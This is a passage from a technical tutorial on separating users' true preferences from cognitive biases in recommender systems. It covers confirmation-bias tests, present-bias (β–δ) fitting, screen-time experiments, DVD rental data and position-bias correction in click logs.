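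This can trap people. In one simulation of 4,000 users, 1,824 got stuck on an item that succeeded only half the time, although a better one was available. After 1,000 choices, the biased users had fallen 17 times as far short of the best item's results as unbiased users had.

The same stubbornness lets an observer detect the bias, by arranging for a favoured item to fail several times in a row and checking whether the user still picks it. In the simulated test, the user starts with beliefs equivalent to five successes and one failure, so they expect the item to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 failures, an unbiased user's expected success rate falls to 5 out of 22, or 23%. That is lower than the 33% and 38% they expect from the two alternatives, so they usually switch. A strongly biased user who registers all 16 failures as successes expects a rate of 21 out of 22, or 95%, and stays with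 the item.

Sixteen rounds were enough to make the two types' next choices almost completely different, far fewer than the theoretical guarantee of 260. A version that lets users choose freely and makes the item fail only when they pick it took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced an average of 9.6 failures, compared with 16.1 in the first version.

On a video service, this would mean showing someone 16 dull videos from a favourite channel to find out whether they notice. Biechy and colleagues consider even this far too disruptive for real use, and say that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that use real evidence against the belief and have users' consent. They have tested only simulated choosers. A person might stay with the channel out of habit or because years of good videos outweigh 16 bad ones.

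The test can also miss a fixed distortion. If failures never feel good (v = 0), biased and unbiased users both experience a forced failure as a failure, so the test cannot tell them apart. In the documentary example v is 0.9, so the biased viewer would enjoy most of the forced failures and the unbiased viewer would enjoy none. The two would then no longer match exactly, but Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify such a user and how many rounds that would take. They also do not know whether passive observation could ever reveal confirmation bias.

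### What a wrong bias model costs

Analysts have to choose some bias model, since assuming that people choose well apart from noise is also a choice. Steinhardt and Evans show how that assumption can mislead, using the example of someone who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. They fit two models, one that allows only random noise and one that also allows extra weight on immediate rewards. After six days of waiting, the noise-only model gives a very high probability that the writer cares less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When the writer does the work, the estimate jumps back to about where it began, because the model now explains all nine days as noise. Under the other model, the probability that the writer doesn't care never gets high.

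A model can predict choices well and still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal but a few wrong details can easily be less accurate. Platform logs make this problem worse because they tend to record the daily tasks but not the goal being pursued.

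Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of a person's bias harms estimates of their rewards. They tested many biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an inflated sense of control, on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true rewards. Treating a biased person as merely noisy was sometimes worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. But a model with the right type of bias and the wrong strength often did much better than the noise-only model, as did one with the wrong form of short-sightedness. For a recommender, this suggests that including present bias at all matters more than choosing between β = 0.7 and β = 0.8.

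Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. An unbiased viewer choosing between late-night clips worth 10 and a night's sleep goes to bed whether the sleep is worth 11 or 14, so the observer can't tell the two values apart. A viewer with β = 0.8 watches the clips if sleep is worth 11 and goes to bed if it is worth 14, so an observer who knows β can learn something about the value of sleep from the choice. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned well ahead revealed almost nothing about their preferences, because they drove in much the same way whatever they wanted. Short-sighted drivers revealed about half of the missing information.

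*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic theorem and an optimistic one about how close the bias model has to be to the person's true behaviour. Under the pessimistic theorem, when actions vary continuously, a model can be as close as you like to that behaviour and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that the analyst happened to observe.

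The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model of behaviour}$$

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward parameters move away from their best values, and the error in the model is a standard distance between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If c is 0.5 and the model's average error is 0.02, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 0.08, and halving the first error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people who played a game about landing a spacecraft. As they moved their model from a near-perfect pilot towards the way people really flew, their estimate of where the players were trying to land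 improved. But the theorem assumes from the start that the data identify the reward, so it offers no protection against degenerate pairs or a clip that is always on top.

### Learning the bias from data

An analyst could try to learn the bias model instead of choosing one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. They simulated people moving around grids of good and bad squares, in twelve versions that differed in bias and noise. They then inferred the rewards, planned the best route for those rewards and measured how much of the available true reward that route collected.

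The method assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough to separate preference from bias, because a planner that minimises rewards with their signs reversed is just as consistent, so the method also needs one of two further assumptions. Either the person's preferences are already known for some of the tasks, or the person is close to optimal, in which case the network is first trained to imitate a perfect planner.

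| How the analyst treats the planner | Share of available reward collected, average of twelve types | Correct predictions of an optimal person's moves in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assumes it is rational apart from noise | 80% | 60% |
| Learns it, with some rewards known | 90% | 62% |
| Learns it, starting from near-optimal | 86% | 64% |
| Learns it with neither aid | 3% | 72% |

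The model in the last row predicted behaviour best, so a team that selected models by predictive accuracy would have picked it, even though it recovered almost nothing of what people wanted.

Despite the gains in the other rows, the learned planners did worse when the person was optimal. They collected about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact planner, because a neural network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and recommended a compromise between using flexible methods and relying on known facts about human biases.

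Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in such knowledge one choice at a time. They work on the training of language models from human feedback, in which people compare two answers and a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher. The chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (r_A - r_B)}}$$

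where r is an answer's reward and λ is a noise parameter, with higher values meaning less noise. If A's reward is higher by 2, people choose it 88% of the time when λ is 1 and 55% of the time when λ is 0.1. Developers normally use one value for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have another language model judge how likely it is that each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and reduce λ for the suspect ones so that they count for less.

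They tested this on questions designed to trigger well-known biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The model trained with a varying noise parameter answered correctly 67.6% of the time. With any fixed value, it did so about 1.8% of the time, because a constant can weaken the majority's signal but not reverse it. The judge supplied the information missing from the labels. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time.

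A recommender could similarly discount choices made at 1 a.m. with autoplay on. The test questions had correct answers, but there is usually no correct answer to whether someone should watch another clip. So the judge's idea of a biased choice would be the normative assumption, and users might reasonably object to it.

### What modest assumptions can recover

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". They show that inference is impossible without assumptions about the planner, and that simplicity is too weak an assumption. Many other assumptions are stronger than simplicity but weaker than assuming that people are rational.

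A weak assumption may be enough to recover the order of a viewer's preferences. The gap between two perceived rates equals (u − v) times the gap between the true rates. For the viewer for whom documentaries felt good at a rate of 0.42 and clips at 0.66, this is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. The order reverses only when v is greater than u. A builder who assumes that u is greater than v, meaning that satisfying evenings feel good more often than unsatisfying ones, can therefore trust the order the viewer settles on, but not the size of the gaps. This assumption seems safe for headphones and less safe for late-night clips.

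Where it isn't safe to assume that the viewer has no bias, a second measure can replace that assumption. Suppose the service asks a sample of viewers how they feel at the end of the evening and again the next day. Documentaries score 42% in the evening and 80% the next day, while clips score 66% and 40%. This gives two equations, 0.8u + 0.2v = 0.42 and 0.4u + 0.6v = 0.66, whose only solution is u = 0.3 and v = 0.9. The builder still has to assume that the next day's answer is the right standard and that the distortion is the same for both kinds of video. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming no bias, and scores for a third kind of video would test whether the distortion is the same across kinds.

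Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what actions alone can reveal about someone who is still discovering their own tastes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They assume that the viewer has "no regret", meaning that the viewer's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. A recommender can then do well by simply assuming that the viewer's latest choice is their favourite. Its total shortfall is at most one unit more than the viewer's. If the viewer loses no more than 100 units of enjoyment over 10,000 choices, the recommender loses no more than 101.

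The data may not reveal how strong a preference is. A viewer who rates thrillers at 0.9 and comedies at 0.8 may watch the same films as one who rates them at 0.9 and 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover such differences under this assumption. If the viewer's choices settle into a logit pattern with a known noise parameter, the differences can be recovered from the share of choices each option gets. Neither assumption fits a user caught in the confirmation trap, whose losses grow with every choice.

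Experiments are often the easiest way for a recommender to separate preference from bias, because the platform controls the display. Moving the football highlights to the top separated the effect of liking from the effect of position without a model of how the viewer thinks. Identifying present bias requires a different kind of variation, in which viewers make choices both in advance and on the spot.

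### Checks to run before fitting

1. Look for a rival explanation by hand. Set every utility to zero and let the bias model do all the work, then reverse the signs of both, then move a constant from an item's utility to its slot effect. If one of these fits every recorded condition and would lead to different recommendations, a longer log won't help.
2. Simulate data with known utilities and biases, using the same displays, hours and choice sets as the real log. Fit the model from several starting points and see whether it recovers the known values. Then simulate ten times as much data. If the estimates still disagree, the problem is identification and not sample size.
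3. Count how often each suspected cause of bias varies, such as the slot, the default and the hour, and find out why it varied. If an earlier recommender chose the display to suit the user's tastes, the variation is confounded with those tastes.
4. Write each normative assumption in one plain sentence and show it to someone who doesn't work on the model. "We count what people say the next day as what they wanted" is a sentence that a user could dispute.
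5. Choose a second measure that the suspected bias is unlikely to affect in the same way, and decide before collecting it which measure counts if the two disagree.
6. Plan to fit at least two types of bias, along with a noise-only model. If they recommend the same items, their disagreement about motives may not matter for this product. If they don't, the range of their answers is a more honest result than the best-fitting one.
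7. If only an experiment can decide, estimate what it will cost the people in it. Prefer reordering a list to showing people things they will dislike, ask for consent where the test could harm them, and set a stopping point in advance.

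## Fitting present bias

Researchers can detect present bias by comparing choices that people made in advance, such as a watch list or a time limit, with choices they made on the spot. Estimating how strong the bias is usually requires a third measurement, such as a rating, a cash payment or the timing of a user's next visit.

### The β–δ model

The standard formula is the one the economist David Laibson used in 1997. At time t, a person values a stream of rewards u as

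$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

The factor δ represents ordinary patience and reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each further period of waiting. The factor β reduces the value of any reward that isn't immediate once, however long the wait. At a discount rate of 5% a year, δ for one week is about 0.999, so a model of evening viewing can set δ to 1.

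Suppose a light film gives a viewer 6 units of enjoyment while watching, and a documentary gives 3 while watching and 5 afterward, when the viewer remembers it and talks about it. The viewer's β is 0.5. For tonight, the light film is worth 6 and the documentary 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, so the viewer picks the light film. For next week, all the rewards lie in the future, so β halves them. The light film is then worth 3 and the documentary 4, so the viewer adds the documentary to the watchlist. When next week comes, the viewer watches a light film again, although neither film has changed and the viewer has learned nothing new about them.

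Without present bias, the documentary would win both times, by 8 to 6. The choice for tonight switches at β = 0.6, where 3 + 5β equals 6. Someone with a β of 0.7 is also present-biased but watches the documentary as planned, so their choices between these two films don't distinguish them from someone with no present bias.

### Two percentages and three unknowns

Real viewers don't make the same choice every time, so the model needs the random error of a logit. Let a be the light film's immediate advantage (3 in the example) and b the documentary's later advantage (5). With noise of scale 1, the log-odds of choosing the light film, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the documentary's, are

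$$\text{tonight: } a - \beta b \qquad\qquad \text{next week: } \beta(a - b)$$

These come to 0.5 and −1, so the viewer picks the light film 62% of the time for tonight and 27% of the time for next week. Many other viewers would produce the same two percentages:

| β | Light film's immediate advantage (a) | Documentary's later advantage (b) | Documentary's overall lead (b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.88 | 6.88 | 5.00 |
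| 0.5 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 7.50 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 30.00 | 31.05 | 1.05 |

Every β between 0 and 1 fits, with a = 1.5/(1 − β) and b = a + 1/β. More evenings of data won't help us choose between the rows. More pairs of films won't help by themselves either, because each pair adds two unknowns, its own a and b, along with its two percentages.

The data do rule out β = 1, which would make the two percentages equal if people chose equally carefully in both situations. If they give less thought to next week's film, the extra noise pulls the percentage for that choice towards 50%. Noise alone could turn 80% into 60%, but not 62% into 27%, because that crosses 50%.

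The documentary is also better overall in every row. A builder who accepts the advance choice as the standard and only needs to know which film to put first therefore doesn't need to determine β. Its value matters when the builder has to predict what happens after a change, or to weigh how much better the documentary is against something else.

### Finding a third measurement

A later rating can determine β if it measures the documentary's overall lead on the same scale as the log-odds. β is 0.5 if that lead is 2 and 0.8 if it is 1.25.

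Star ratings aren't measured in log-odds, but asking for two ratings of each film solves this problem. Suppose viewers rate how much fun each film was while they watched it and, a week later, how good a use of the evening it was overall. If the light film is 1.5 stars ahead on the first question and 1 star behind on the second, the ratio of a to b − a is 1.5, which fits only β = 0.5. If it is 3 stars ahead and half a star behind, the ratio is 6 and β is 0.8. The size of a star cancels out of the ratio, as long as it is the same for both questions.

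Ratings can carry some of the same bias as choices. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) assume only that people give lasting value more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. In the film example, if the overall rating counts just 80% of the documentary's later reward, the documentary's lead appears to be 1 instead of 2, and an analyst using the single-rating method will wrongly conclude that β is 1 and the viewer has no present bias.

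An experiment can estimate β without ratings by changing only the immediate part of the reward. Suppose a service removes the adverts from the light film and tells a random half of its viewers. This makes the film more enjoyable by some amount x whenever they watch it, so the log-odds of choosing it rise by x for tonight and by βx for next week. If the rises are 0.4 and 0.2, β is 0.5, and the analyst doesn't need to know x, a or b. The method assumes that viewers can foresee how much next week's adverts would annoy them, and that the two kinds of choice are equally noisy. A second experiment can check the assumption about noise by changing only the later reward, for example by adding an online discussion the day after the documentary. If the assumption holds, both log-odds should shift by the same amount.

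### DVD queues

Some services have incidentally recorded both advance and immediate choices for years. Customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post, kept an ordered list of films they wanted and could have three at home at a time, with no late fees. The list showed what they planned to watch, and the order of returns roughly showed what they watched first. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006.

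They first needed to separate films with mostly long-term benefits ("should" films) from those with mostly short-term ones ("want" films). They asked 145 American volunteers to rate a sample of films on both scales and subtracted one score from the other. They then used a regression on genre, age rating and other features to predict scores for the full catalogue of 17,258 films. The regression explained 44% of the variation in the scores for 500 films. A wartime documentary, *Kokoda Frontline*, ranked as the film people most felt they should watch.

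Customers kept "should" films longer. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 1.5 days (17%) longer than the action film *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues also found 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had ordered one after the other and could have had at home together. Customers returned the second film first 13.3% of the time when the first film was the more worthy of the two, and 11.3% of the time when it was the less worthy.

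Present bias predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small. If the first group had reversed at the lower rate, it would have had about 120 fewer reversals out of 1,478, so most reversals probably had other causes. The true effect may be larger, since in some pairs the customer had already watched the first film when the second arrived.

Milkman and colleagues considered two other explanations for why customers keep documentaries longer. One is that customers might like them more and watch them twice. But should films were slightly less popular, and restricting the analysis to the 200 most popular titles increased the effect on holding time by over 30%. The other is that customers might sensibly keep a documentary at home for the rare evening when they are in the mood for one. In that case the gap in holding times should persist as customers gain experience, but it shrank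 by more than a third for each standard deviation of extra rental experience. Milkman and colleagues think customers learned to manage their present bias. If customers had instead learned how seldom they wanted a documentary, they should have ordered fewer, and they didn't.

The rentals provide the two percentages in the film example but not the third measurement needed to estimate β, so they are evidence only that β is below 1. They are also weak evidence about any one person. When Milkman and colleagues fitted each customer separately, with about 26 rentals apiece, they found longer holding times for should films in 55% of customers, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A service that used such a log to label individual customers as present-biased would mislabel many of them.

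### Paying people to use their phones less

Experimenters can use money as a known unit of measurement. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their Android phones to record screen time. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

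A random quarter of participants could earn a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They learned about the bonus three weeks before that period began. Separately, a random 60% got a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. Everyone also predicted their future use and could earn a small reward for accuracy.

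| Measurement | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Use while the bonus was running | 56 minutes a day less | How strongly use responds to money |
| Use in the two three-week periods after it ended | 19, then 12 minutes a day less | How strong the habit is and how fast it fades |
| Use between the announcement and the start | 5 minutes a day less | Whether people plan around their habits |
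| Use with the limit tool, over 12 weeks | 22 minutes a day less | Temptation |
| Actual use compared with predicted use | 6 minutes a day more | Naivety about temptation |

This design separates habit from present bias, which a usage log would mix together. People's use did not return to its old level as soon as the payments stopped, as it would have if they had only been giving in to temptation each day. Nobody was paid to cut down with the limits, so people who used them must have wanted less screen time than they expected to choose in the moment. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limit tool for three weeks.

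Allcott and colleagues model temptation as an extra reward of γ dollars per hour that affects people only at the moment of use. The bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, so reducing it by a full hour would take a bonus of about $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks, which is equivalent to a γ of $1.09 an hour. By the same conversion, the prediction error of 6 minutes is equivalent to $0.27 an hour, which suggests that participants underestimated their temptation by a quarter.

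Habit then magnifies the effect, because someone who uses an app less today has a weaker urge to open it next week. According to the fitted model, each minute of steady daily use sustains about 0.49 minutes more through habit, so removing 24.3 minutes of temptation would eventually cut use by 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day. That is 31% of average use, the source of the much-quoted finding that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

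Only about half of those 48 minutes come from an effect measured in the experiment. The rest depends on assuming that demand is linear, that habits fade by a constant proportion, and that time limits affect habits the same way payments do. There is some evidence against the last assumption. The model predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as the habit weakens, but the measured effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits work differently when people use self-control tools.

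Other assumptions make the estimate more conservative. The main calculation assumes the limits removed all temptation, although many participants overrode them. Most alternative methods gave a higher γ, between about $1 and $3 an hour. But the surveys guided people through setting their limits, and an ordinary settings menu would probably have had less effect. Participants moved roughly half of the saved time to other apps on the same phone.

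In the policy paper *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) repeat the 31% figure, using the same data from 2020. They point out that short-video feeds have grown dramatically since then and may have changed both the kind and the amount of addictive use. The estimate is therefore a poor default for modelling a video feed today.

The estimate of γ also does not determine β. In a β–δ model, an hour on the app has a later cost c, such as lost sleep. People count c in full when they plan but count only βc when they choose. The difference, (1 − β)c, corresponds to γ. If people value the bonus at face value, a γ of $1.09 could mean a β of 0.5 and a later cost of $2.18 an hour, or a β of 0.8 and a later cost of $5.45. Allcott and colleagues needed only γ to estimate how much people would use their phones without temptation.

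Their experiment also shows a risk in estimating β from how people prepare for the future. The model predicts that people who took full account of their habits would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day before the bonus began, to make the paid weeks easier. In the last week and a half before the bonus, participants cut it by only 2 minutes a day. Yet they predicted quite accurately that the bonus would have lasting effects, so they knew about the habit but acted as if they hadn't thought about it. A dynamic model that leaves out this inattention will produce a β that is far too low, which makes present bias look extreme.

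### Inferring beliefs and temptation together

A person may also abandon a plan because they are mistaken about the facts. Evans and colleagues, whose diners Alice and Beth appeared earlier, fit false beliefs and present bias at the same time. Instead of β, they use a smooth curve that divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person prefers $100 now. If the $100 is 30 days away and the $110 is 31 days away, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44 today, so the person prefers to wait for the $110.

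In the model, a diner has a value for each restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a discount rate k, a noise level and a type: unbiased, naive or sophisticated. When a naive diner plans ahead, the model discounts later rewards by their delay from the starting point. For a sophisticated diner, it measures delay afresh from each step, so the diner correctly foresees giving in at the donut shop. The program calculates how likely each diner in a grid of possible diners would be to take the observed route. It then combines these likelihoods with the prior probabilities, which here are equal across the grid.

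The result is a set of explanations with a probability for each. If Beth takes the long way to the vegetarian café, she may be avoiding the donut shop. If a noodle shop on that route has closed, she may instead have been heading there, unaware that it had closed. The model assigns probability to both explanations until another walk gives evidence for one over the other.

In one test, the diner chooses donuts twice and the café once, taking the long detour to reach the café. Under a model without temptation, the diner prefers donuts and the detour is noise. The full model gives a 59% probability that the diner prefers the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them said the diner preferred the café.

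The agreement is encouraging but weak. The margin of error on the human figure was 7 percentage points, so the group may really have been evenly split. In another experiment, people who wrote their own explanations of a single walk mentioned the same three main causes that the model ranked highest, and temptation ranked below false beliefs and plain preference for both the people and the model. But these comparisons test only whether the model's inferences about an invented diner match people's. Nobody could check whether either set of inferences was right, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

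A Bayesian method doesn't solve the identification problem either. When the choices fit a β of 0.5 and a β of 0.8 about equally well, the estimate depends on the prior. The 59% figure also depends on prior assumptions, and it rises when the analyst assumes that very noisy behaviour is less likely. For a recommender, it is worth rerunning the model with several priors and reporting any conclusion that changes.

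### Return visits

People can scroll for an hour on impulse, so whether they come back the next week may be better evidence of whether the hour was worth it. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses the timing of visits as this kind of evidence. It starts from an earlier model in which impulse and considered choice both lengthen a session, so session length can't separate the two.

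In their model, every session temporarily raises the rate at which a user returns. One part of the increase comes from "moreishness", the immediate pull of the content, and fades quickly. The other comes from its utility and fades slowly. If r₁ and r₂ are the two rates of fading, a session adds the following to the rate of visits after a time t:

$$m\, r_1 e^{-r_1 t} + v\, r_2 e^{-r_2 t}$$

Here m and v are the average numbers of extra visits that the session's moreishness and utility directly trigger. Suppose both are 0.25, time is in days, and r₁ and r₂ are 4 and 1, the values in most of the simulations. Immediately after the session, moreishness adds 1 visit a day to the rate and utility adds 0.25. After about 11 hours they contribute equally, and after a day utility contributes five times as much. A model fitted to many visits can learn from this difference in timing which kinds of item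 produce which effect.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data would identify both effects for each user if the two rates of fading differ, the sessions contain a sufficiently varied mix of items, and what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. An ordinary recommender breaks the last condition because it uses the record of earlier visits to choose today's items. A platform could meet that condition by choosing items at random in some sessions.

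Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. It recovered the users' tastes well when r₁ was 4 and r₂ was 1, but failed when both were 1. Ranking by the estimated utility gave users the best available items. Ranking by utility and moreishness combined, as a stand-in for engagement, lost almost half of the possible utility even when utility and moreishness were only slightly opposed. The amount of data was unrealistic. The test of different fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions for a single user, which would take 280 years to collect at ten sessions a day. They suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, which would help if those users also have similar tastes.

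The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but calling the slow one utility is an assumption. The phone experiment gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because habit made the effect of the bonus last well after the payments ended. A habit of opening an app at bedtime would also bring people back for weeks, and the return model would count it as utility. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, and cite studies that found a positive correlation between utility and retention. A platform could test the assumption by surveying a sample of users to check whether the items with slow effects are the ones they are glad to have watched.

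### Explanations that resemble present bias

Habit can also distort the estimates from a β–δ model. If someone plans to read but opens a video app at 11 p.m. because they always do, the choice will count as impatience in the model. One check is to pay a random group to stay off the app for a few weeks, as in the phone experiment, and then track their use. If it recovers only slowly, that points to habit.

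Boredom can also lead viewers to abandon a plan. A viewer may add a documentary to a watchlist on Sunday, watch three others by Thursday and then want a comedy. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) includes this effect in its model of engagement, where interest falls with extended consumption. Unlike present bias, boredom can push viewers toward either genre, so someone who has watched comedies all week may switch to a documentary. An analyst can add recent viewing to the model and see how much of the apparent present bias remains.

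Between making a list and choosing a film, people also read reviews and hear what their friends thought. Their tastes may change as well, partly because of what the service shows them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that assumes tastes are fixed while its recommendations shift them. To test for such changes, the service can ask viewers to choose one film for that same evening and one for a week later. A present-biased viewer will still choose the documentary for the following week, while a viewer who has heard that it is dull will reject it for both dates. Boredom could pass within a week, so this test doesn't replace the check on recent viewing.

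A fitted β that varies with the type of item is suspect, because β in the formula describes how a person treats delay, whatever the reward. The third measurement may be wrong. Suppose a viewer's β is 0.5 and a documentary's overall lead is 2, but people exaggerate how much they value documentaries, so the ratings show a lead of 4. The same 27% for next week then implies a β of 0.25. If ratings of cookery programmes are accurate, the viewer will appear twice as patient about cookery as about documentaries.

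Differences in the amount of use can also look like differences in temptation. In the phone experiment, the limits that participants set would have cut their earlier Facebook use by an average of 20 minutes a day, compared with 10 for browsers, 8 for YouTube and 6 for Instagram. But they had been using Facebook far more than the others. As a share of earlier use, the cut was largest for YouTube (35%), followed by Facebook (29%), Instagram (25%) and browsers (23%).

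The same participants wanted to spend slightly more time on music and podcasts. A single temptation term that adds γ to every hour on any app can't explain this, because it only leads to overuse. A single β below 1 can explain it, because it makes people overuse apps whose downsides come later and underuse apps whose benefits come later.

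## Fitting position, choice-set and framing effects

Users' choices depend partly on an item's position in the list, the other items shown with it and how the display describes it. A platform controls all three, so it can usually measure their effects with a small experiment. Without one, an analyst can easily mistake differences between items or between users for effects of the display. Some often-cited evidence of context effects probably results from this mistake.

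### Seeing an item and judging it

The usual model of position splits a click into two events. The user has to see the item and then has to judge it relevant, meaning worth opening. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$P(\text{click} \mid \text{user, item, position}) = P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{user, item}) \times P(\text{seen} \mid \text{position})$$

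Suppose users always see the top slot but see the third slot only half the time. They click a comedy clip in the top slot 12% of the time and a documentary in the third slot 8% of the time. Relevance is the chance that users click an item they have seen, so it is 12% for the clip and 8% divided by 0.5, or 16%, for the documentary. Ranking by relevance instead of clicks therefore moves the documentary above the clip.

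*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) builds this division into the training of a ranking model. Each click is weighted by one over the chance that the user saw the slot. In 100 displays, the clip's 12 clicks count once each, and the documentary's 8 clicks count twice each, for a weighted total of 12 for the clip and 16 for the documentary. According to *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020), a model trained on clicks weighted this way converges to the one that true relevance labels would produce.

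Weighting each click by the inverse of the chance that users looked at its slot makes the estimates noisy, because clicks in rarely seen slots get large weights. If users look at the twentieth slot 2% of the time, each click there counts as 50. An item with a relevance of 16% gets about three clicks in 1,000 displays at that slot. Three clicks give an estimate of 15%, and a fourth raises it to 20%. Engineers often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but underrates items that usually appear far down the list.

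Researchers can measure how often people look at each slot with an eye tracker. A live service can get similar information from clicks by randomly swapping the items at two ranks, an experiment that *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) credits to Joachims and colleagues. Both slots then hold the same mix of items, so any difference in clicks comes from the slot. If the top slot gets clicks 10% of the time and the third slot 5%, users see the third slot half as often as the top slot. With 10,000 displays per slot, the margin of error on that ratio is about 0.05.

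The swap gives only the ratio, which is enough for ranking. If users really see the top slot 80% of the time and the third slot 40%, the two relevances become 15% and 20%, and the documentary still ranks first.

An ordinary log is a poor substitute for the swap. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) examines an app that matches workers with one-off shifts. Workers were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth job in a list as a favourite than the first. But the app had not randomised the order, so the jobs further down may have been less suitable, and the paper presents the figure as descriptive. If a company has used several ranking algorithms rather than a single fixed one, it can compare the same item at the different ranks they gave it.

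The formula also assumes that a slot affects only whether users see an item. If users trust the top result more, they are also more likely to click an item there once they see it. A team can check this by moving both strong and weak items between slots. If only seeing matters, moving an item from the top slot to the third cuts its click rate by the same proportion whether it is strong or weak, for example from 40% to 20% and from 4% to 2%. If the strong item's rate halves but the weak item's falls from 8% to 2%, the formula is wrong.

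Differences between users cause another error. Suppose half of all users read the whole list and the other half read only the top item. The thorough readers open a certain lecture 16% of the time when they see it, and the others would never open it, so its average relevance is 8%. In the third slot, only the thorough readers see the lecture, so 8% of all users click on it. Dividing by the average chance of seeing the slot, 0.5, gives 16%, twice the true figure. Estimating the chance of seeing a slot separately for different kinds of user corrects this error.

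In this model, an item also needs little more than clicks to count as relevant. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes a user who clicks as revealing that the item is relevant. A clip that everyone opens and later regrets therefore scores as highly as one that everyone opens and enjoys. Correcting for position does not remove any present bias in the clicks.

### Stopping at the first acceptable item

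Whether someone sees a slot can also depend on what is above it. In the cascade model, which *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) attributes to Craswell and colleagues, the user examines items from the top down and, in the simplest form, stops at the first click.

The headphone shopper in the first section follows this heuristic. Out of 1,000 such shoppers, 500 reach the second pair and 250 reach the third. Dividing each pair's sales by the number of shoppers who reached it gives 50% for all three, which correctly shows that shoppers like them equally.

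A model that gives each slot a fixed chance of being seen would fail here as soon as the list changed. If the shop puts a pair on top that only 10% of 1,000 shoppers accept, 900 reach the second slot and 450 buy there. An analyst who still assumes that half of all shoppers see the second slot will estimate the relevance of the pair there at 90% instead of 50%.

The simplest cascade model is too strict for a feed, where people open several items in one visit or leave halfway down without opening any. Later click models relax it, for instance by letting the user continue after a click. All of these models estimate how often people accept an item, which may be a poor measure of how much they like it. For example, a shopper might buy the first item she would rate above 6 out of 10. If a 7 is listed above a 9, she buys the 7 without seeing the 9, but if the order is reversed, she buys the 9. Both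 items have a 100% acceptance rate when she sees them, so the shop would need her to compare them side by side to learn which she prefers.

### Pulls between options

Even when people see every option, the options can affect one another. Psychologists and marketing researchers have described three main patterns:

- **Decoy effect:** an option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, makes B more attractive.
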